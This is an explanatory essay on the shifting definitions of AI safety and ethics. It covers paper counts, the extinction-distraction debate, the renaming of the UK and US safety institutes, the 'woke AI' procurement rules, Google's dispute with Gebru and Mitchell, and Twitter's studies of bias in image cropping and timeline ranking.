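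Two imaginary papers show the effect. One makes an image classifier work despite wrong labels, and the other measures how a chatbot describes Black job applicants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search is more likely to find the classifier paper, while Silva and Oduro's rules put that paper under reliability and the chatbot paper under ethics. On the broad definition, the chatbot paper clearly counts as safety, as do the 77 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus that name Black communities. Changing the definition would be enough to raise the number of safety papers that name Black communities from zero to 77.

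The counts are still useful, because Silva and Oduro's zero shows what companies' own definition of safety leaves out, and the review shows how much ordinary engineering is called safety. Both are harder to use as evidence of what "the field" cares about. Even under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72 percent, and an abstract on any of these topics may not show whether its author is worried about extinction or wants to improve a chatbot.

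### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. An essay in Scientific American accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) described a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss.

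*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. These effects then draw attention away from present harms.

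They found most of this unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone in government worried about superintelligence. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophes. Funding for AI ethics organisations also continued. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, but not that attention is a fixed sum. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.)

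Their evidence rules out a collapse in concern about present harms. Many critics suspect that this concern would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. Silva and Oduro's counts have the same limit. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of all accepted papers while safety papers multiplied, but nobody knows what that share would have been without the growth in safety papers.

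An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

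Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table shows how much reading the extinction items changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
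|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

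Reading the extinction items made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, made AI seem more capable of present harm too. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is consistent with extinction warnings distracting people from present harms. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

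The paper's title is slightly stronger than these results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more accurately that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also weak exposure compared with years of news coverage.

### Attention is not a budget

A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about deepfakes. But a research department has a fixed number of posts, at least until the next budget. If it has twenty and gives fifteen to catastrophic-risk work, five are left for everything else. Chips and the hours lawyers spend reviewing papers before publication are limited in the same way.

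Hoes and Gilardi measured nineteen outcomes across their experiments, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition. None was a decision about a company's money or staff. A handful of executives make those decisions, not a sample of the public, and they have revenue targets and often strong views about superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise chatbots, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether it occurs in funding and institutional agendas.

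Spending on catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily crowd out other research either, because the money may come out of product development or from a donor who would never have paid for a study of hiring software. Experts asked to choose among risks also don't necessarily split into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each name three top concerns out of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent.

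Companies' published research is the closest thing to a measure of their priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, broadly defined, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on bias largely to the universities. After dividing credit for joint papers, the researchers counted six company papers on topics such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction or relationships with chatbots.

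Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' mix of research on both commercial motives and ideas about existential risk, but their data can't separate the two. Alignment training makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers pay for, while a study showing that users become dependent on it could be used against the company in a lawsuit. A company with no interest in extinction might therefore publish much the same mix. Universities have no chatbot to protect, but they rarely have access to chat logs. Risks that appear once a product is in use, such as misinformation, bad medical advice or addictive design, were the subject of 6 percent of their generative AI papers and 4 percent of the companies'.

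Published papers are also a poor guide to staffing, since a company could employ fifty people on bias and publish none of their findings. Which teams a company cuts when money is short would be better evidence. If social-impact work loses resources because of fear of extinction, catastrophic-risk teams should survive the cuts that end social-impact teams. If commercial pressure is the cause, both kinds of team should be in danger once they cost more than they bring in.

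## How governments narrowed the term

Governments can also influence which teams an AI company keeps, because they buy its models, test them and can make some kinds of research politically awkward. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, using "safety" in its broad sense. By the summer of 2025 both had dropped the word from their institutes' names.

### The full spectrum

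On 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI Safety Summit, Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She accepted that AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. She also asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman to be threatened with deepfakes, for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to be imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

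Harris was deliberately redefining the term. A White House briefing note in the archive of The American Presidency Project (2023) lists "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's three goals. She also announced the US institute and said that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

Chen, who wanted campaigners to avoid the word "safety", thought the speech was smart politics. President Biden's executive order that week dealt with housing, work and education as well as technical rules for the most advanced models, so it offered something to both camps. Chen had feared that campaigners would get audits and little else. Official testing soon stopped covering much of what they cared about.

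### Britain drops bias

The British institute began with a wide remit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four areas that the institute's early evaluations would probably cover: misuse, societal impacts, weak safeguards and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute might also build tools to check training data for bias. The paper stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

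On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

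Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, but the paper was only a plan, and he may have been right about what his staff had been doing. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports work on discrimination. But the institute was the body that tested leading companies' models before release, so moving work on bias elsewhere probably meant that no government tester would look for it at that stage.

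The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute objected on different grounds in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw the safety institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that cyber vulnerabilities in such systems could threaten national security.

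### Safety and security

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

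They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't stop an attacker, Eve, who can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To stop Eve, Alice has to calculate the number with a key that only she and Bob have. In the same way, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can be well protected from hackers but biased.

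Under these definitions, bias is a safety problem, and so is a model that pursues the wrong goal without anybody attacking it. Britain dropped only bias, although an institute that worked only on security would have dropped both. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas.

The British government was using "security" in a different sense from Lin and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with protecting an AI system from people. The institute is meant to protect the country from dangerous uses of AI, and from AI itself. For example, the new criminal misuse team studies offenders such as someone who downloads a freely available image model and makes child sexual abuse images with it, even though he hasn't hacked anything. "Security" in this sense covers any harm that the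 government considers serious enough, whatever its cause.

Bias can matter even to a body concerned only with attackers. Lin and colleagues point out that an adversary could exploit a model's predictable biases to target disinformation. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called the British change a potentially dangerous narrowing. It also noted that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so the new name would be hard to translate.

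### The American institute

The US institute's original purpose was broad but vague. Harris had promised "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". In May 2024, NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute, published a strategy for it. The strategy was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical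 weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

The table compares the topics in the official descriptions. A topic that an official text does not name is not necessarily forbidden.

| Topic | UK, 2023 | UK, from February 2025 | US, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
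| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Manipulation of people's views | Included | Still a research area | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Included | Not named in the announcement | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out as a focus | Not named |

The American list leaves out loss of control, which makes it narrower than even the narrow sense of AI safety. The word "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to add, since the worst cases concern systems that nobody has built yet. But "such as" gives staff some room to add topics. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That fairly describes the weapons and cyber testing, but not Harris's full spectrum.

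Neither government was following a scientific consensus that bias falls outside safety. The first full International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, came out about two weeks before Kyle's announcement. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include bias and loss of control, while systemic risks include damage to privacy and disruption to jobs. The British government had commissioned the report and planned for the institute to house its secretariat. In his letter, Kyle cited the report as a warning about models acting without human direction, but did not mention that it also covers bias.

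### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House began discussing bias again, but with a different meaning. In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump (2025) called diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI". Harris had used "existential" to describe the effects of a biased algorithm. The order's examples included a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. In this account, developers introduce bias by trying to correct for it.

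Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer can meet the second requirement partly through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything.

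The budget office turned this into purchasing rules that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores;
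- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency can ask for more, including details of the safety filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with another country's rules. One suggested test compares the model's responses to paired prompts on political topics, such as a request for a poem praising a Republican senator and another for a poem praising a Democrat. If a supplier refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the supplier the cost of removing the system.

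The rules are weaker than the order's language suggests. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the rules mainly require information and do not ban any particular model. They exempt national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the rules for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

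Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. In May the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers, including those who buy for the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

A company that wants federal customers therefore has a new reason to employ people who test for political slant. Its reasons to pay for research on racial discrimination are less clear. The order condemns discrimination by race or sex, so a study of whether a model marks down black job applicants should be acceptable. But it also objects to models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A cautious lawyer might ask the researchers to change their vocabulary or prefer that they publish nothing.

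### Goodwill and political pressure

Testing agreements influence companies less visibly. A developer that lets a government institute test a model before release has to assign engineers to the work, answer questions and fix what the testers find. If the testers study weapons and hacking, the company needs staff who understand those subjects, but there is no similar outside demand for a social-impact team's work.

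Companies can also withdraw their cooperation. The British institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and early access to leading models, but it cannot force anyone to share a model. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release but warned that its access had been under threat. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has some reason to avoid topics that embarrass them, although there is no evidence that this is why Britain dropped the topic of bias. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

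The American body is in a weaker position. By November 2026 it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. The public therefore cannot easily tell which risks the US government now tests for.

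Political pressure can affect companies that have neither a contract nor a testing agreement. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described Elon Musk's attempt to redefine "AI safety" as removing the guardrails that stop a model from giving offence. Companies had added those guardrails partly to reduce racist output, and critics on the right saw the clumsier ones as proof that the models were "woke". After the 2025 order, the president shared that view. Catastrophic-risk work is less exposed to this charge, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models showed that it can still become a political target.

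However, official definitions cannot explain the first cuts to companies' ethics and social-impact teams. Google fell out with the leaders of its Ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and Twitter, Microsoft and Meta made their cuts in 2022 and 2023, while the White House was still asking for more work on bias.

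## Google's Ethical AI team, 2018 to 2021

Google's Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, who mainly researched the social and ethical effects of AI. Its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left in the winter of 2020–21 after a dispute over a paper. Much of the correspondence became public, so outsiders can follow the dispute almost day by day.

### A research team that also changed products

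Mitchell founded the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial programs that detect gender in photographs were nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for black women. One of the programs came from Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time.

The team belonged to Google Brain, an AI lab within Google Research. Its leaders reported to Samy Bengio, who worked under a vice president, Megan Kacholia. Jeff Dean ran research as a whole. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) described Google's other responsible AI teams as more closely tied to business priorities. The Ethical AI team had more independence and hired sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.

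The team's best-known product was the model card, a short document that describes where an algorithm works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted model cards to show, for example, how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images. The team also found that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to call an engineer "he". The team raised this quietly with an engineer on the project, and after further discussions Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also helped persuade Google to limit face recognition to public figures and offer it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

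The team had to win these changes by persuasion. Mitchell sometimes wrote safeguards for product teams herself, because Google didn't regularly assign engineers to that work. Publishing could also be slow. Managers had held up Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months, and Mitchell went through several rounds of meetings with lawyers over a paper on detecting smiles.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

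In September 2020, forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. Two responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru and Mitchell's team. That month Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided to write a paper on the risks of such models. It had seven authors, five of them at Google.

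In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. They reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

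Training on this scale uses a lot of electricity. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That project was unusual because it searched automatically through many model designs. The researchers who made the estimate also put one training run of BERT at about 0.65 tonnes, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) compared to a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Companies train their models many times, but 284 tonnes is still a poor guide to the emissions from an ordinary run.

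The training text was a separate problem, because a bigger collection is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI had built GPT-2's training data from pages linked on Reddit, and 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. A filter for the 745-gigabyte collection removed any page containing one of about 400 words, mostly to do with sex, and so probably removed many pages that gay people had written about their own lives. Nobody could check such large collections by hand. Bender and colleagues advised developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document.

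The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. A language model learns which words tend to occur together but, in Bender and colleagues' view, not what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent text, and may trust the model's output too much. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The claim that models understand nothing is harder to defend for today's far more capable systems, but the paper's arguments about energy and data do not depend on it.

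Bender and colleagues also asked who large language models would harm. People in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas, yet nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language they speak. Stereotypes in the training text would most harm the groups they describe, including people who never use a language model but are sorted or ranked by a company's software. If a model's text misled someone, no author would be accountable for it.

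This concerned Google's most profitable business. In October 2019 the company had told journalists that BERT was helping its search engine understand long queries. When a journalist asked whether the advertising team used BERT too, an executive replied, "I'm sure they must be applying it." Google's researchers were working on more powerful successors, and following the paper's advice on documentation would probably have meant training them on much less text.

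### From approval to ultimatum

Gebru told Dean about the paper that October, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Gebru and her co-authors then sent it to FAccT, the fairness conference.

In late November, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to withdraw the paper, or remove her own name and those of several Google colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable, but being vague about why. Kacholia then gave Bengio a list of the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the list included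 complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

Gebru answered with six pages of comments and asked how she could revise the paper. On 1 December she offered to take her name off it if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent for future papers. If not, she would leave after preparing her team. Silicon UK's *Support Grows For 'Fired' Google AI Expert* gives her colleagues' version of the conditions, which also included a series of meetings with the team and a clear statement of what research Google would accept.

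The same day, Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain. She accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying it made no difference. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the full message and Dean's later email to staff.

On 2 December Kacholia turned down the offer and told Gebru that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Kacholia added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

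Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of her co-lead and ran a script to search her own work email for notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. Google's security software detected the script, and the company suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. A research director and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a hastily called meeting, with little explanation, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

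| Disputed point | Google's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| How Gebru left | She resigned, and Google accepted | Google fired her |
| Notice for the review | The authors gave one day, but Google requires two weeks | Gebru warned the press and policy staff before writing the paper, and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers |
| Quality of the paper | It ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias | It had 128 references, and Bender was open to adding more |
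| Why Mitchell lost her job | She removed confidential business documents and colleagues' private data | Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity |

The first disagreement is mostly about what to call events that both sides agree on. Gebru had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and made her leave immediately.

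Dean's criticism of the paper is harder to accept as a full explanation. The draft that MIT Technology Review read did mention several efforts to make models smaller and measure their bias, though it argued that they were not enough. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors can usually fix missing citations in an afternoon. Google was also willing to let the paper appear with its supposed flaws as long as its employees' names were not on it, which suggests that the company was mainly worried about being associated with the argument.

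Google has never made clear who decided to stop the paper. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected rival responsible AI teams, who may have felt that Gebru was intruding on their work. Google said managers had withheld their detailed feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

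Running a script to copy company email could well break security rules, whatever Mitchell's reasons. The dispute is over what she took and whether Google would have fired someone less critical of the company for the same thing. Google finished its investigation of Gebru's exit the day it dismissed Mitchell but did not release the findings, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

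The paper came out in March 2021 with four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to a note at the end, it had seven authors, and some had removed their names because their employer required it.

### Who approved the research

Google had been tightening its control over research for months before the dispute. Reuters revealed the change that December in a story that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Under a policy that employees said began in June, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain topics, including race, gender, political affiliation, China, the oil industry, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through this review.

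In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had drafted a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In the draft, they had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed all references to Google products.

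Another team had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, the team kept this finding but removed a passage on how reproducing such material might break copyright or European privacy law.

### Protest and reorganisation

Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter protesting against Gebru's removal. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, later put the total at about 7,000, including some 2,700 Google employees. On 16 December Gebru's colleague Alex Hanna sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the Ethical AI team's list of demands. The team wanted apologies, the offer of a more senior job for Gebru, a new reporting line without Kacholia and a public commitment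 to academic integrity. It insisted that ethics research must be able to challenge Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*).

FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Bengio left for Apple. Pichai and Dean made some concessions, such as judging executives partly on workforce diversity. Dean also apologised for the company's lack of sensitivity. The Ethical AI team had asked for more freedom from commercial interests, but Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's goals and priorities. A company source said this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics.

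On 18 February 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Croak had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper the previous autumn. She would manage ten teams, according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*. VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* reported that Google's announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell.

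Gebru concluded that such research needed money from outside the industry and founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). Hanna and another member of the old team, Dylan Baker, left Google for DAIR in February 2022. In their resignation letters, published together as *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022), they blamed racism and inequality within the company.

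Google's responsible AI work kept growing without them. In March 2022, Jana counted more than 200 people in Croak's centre and a second team that dealt with governance (*Lift as you lead*, 2022). Many of them had probably already worked in other groups at Google. But headcount would not have revealed what went wrong in 2020, when Google tried to stop a paper without cutting any research posts. Control over publication can matter as much as the number of researchers, because the public learns only what a company allows them to publish.

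Google kept studying the social effects of AI. In early 2023 Google Research still had a team called Technology, AI, Society and Culture, whose social scientists and computer scientists worked on fairness with the communities that AI affects. In April 2024 Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, which develops the company's Gemini models. The move brought them closer to the people who build the models but left them with less of the relative independence that Gebru and Mitchell's team had. It is unclear how many of them were still doing social-impact work by the end of 2026, or who had to approve what they published.

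## The cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, 2022 and 2023

Twitter let its ethics researchers publish findings that embarrassed the company, which Google had tried to stop its own researchers from doing. In 2021, in the months after Google's break with Gebru and Mitchell, Twitter formed a team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in applied AI ethics. Gizmodo (2022) reported that the team sought out respected researchers who openly criticised big technology companies. The team lasted less than two years. Between September 2022 and November 2023, Microsoft also dissolved one team with a similar purpose, and Meta dissolved two.

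### Which face the crop kept

From 2018, Twitter cropped large photographs into previews using software trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look. The software scored each point on a grid and cropped the picture around the highest-scoring one. In autumn 2020, users posted photographs that showed a black person and a white person, and the previews kept only the white face. According to a later Engadget article, Twitter at first said its checks had found no racial or gender bias.

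Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, two of whom belonged to Chowdhury's team, tested the complaint in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted photographs of celebrities into four groups, black women, black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. Software with no preference would have picked each group half the time.

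Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as distances from that even split. Women were 8 points above it when paired with men, so the software chose them about 58 percent of the time. White people were 4 points above it when paired with black people. That distance was 7 points among women and 2 among men. The software chose white women over black men 63.5 percent of the time.

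The margin of error, about one percentage point, accounts only for random sampling from a fixed set of pictures. The set included 213 white women, all well known, who may not resemble the people in ordinary users' photographs.

It was less clear what caused the gap. When the software scored each photograph separately, the advantage of white men over black men reversed, and that of white women over black women shrank. Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast was partly to blame, because light skin stands out against a dark background, and most of the photographs had one. They added that this would not excuse the result. They found little support for another complaint, that the software cropped to women's bodies. In 100 pictures of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports shirt.

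Adjusting the scores until every group won half the time would have solved only part of the problem, because the software always chose the single highest point. A tiny difference in score could decide who was cut from the preview, and everyone who posted the same picture got the same crop. Yee and colleagues advised Twitter to stop cropping this way and give users more control. By the time Twitter published the findings in May 2021, its phone apps already showed photos of standard proportions in full.

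The finding contradicted Twitter's earlier statement, but acting on it cost Twitter little because its revenue did not depend on how it cropped photographs. The team next studied the home timeline, which determines what people see when they open the app.

### Whose tweets the timeline spread

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank the timeline in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users with the old version, which showed the newest tweets first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this control group, which included nearly two million accounts that were active every day, to measure how the ranking affected political tweets. Moritz Hardt, who had helped run the 2014 fairness workshop, was a paid consultant on the study.

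The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They then counted how many users in each legislator's country saw the tweets between April and August 2020, and calculated:

amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users reached ÷ share of control users reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reached 10 percent of the control group and 20 percent of people with the ranked timeline, their amplification was 100 percent.

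The ranking spread every party's tweets further, but in six of the seven countries it helped the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was largest in Canada, where the ranking boosted the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain it boosted the Conservatives by 176 percent and Labour by 112 percent. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Being in government did not explain the pattern, because the Conservatives governed Britain but were in opposition in Canada. The ranking generally boosted far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

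Individual politicians on the right, however, gained no more than those on the left. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose the ranking brings each of two politicians in the same party ten extra readers. The party gains twenty readers if they are all different people, but only ten if both politicians gain the same ones.

The comparison probably understated the effect of ranking, because people in the control group still saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had retweeted. Twitter also used the experiment to improve the ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the study.

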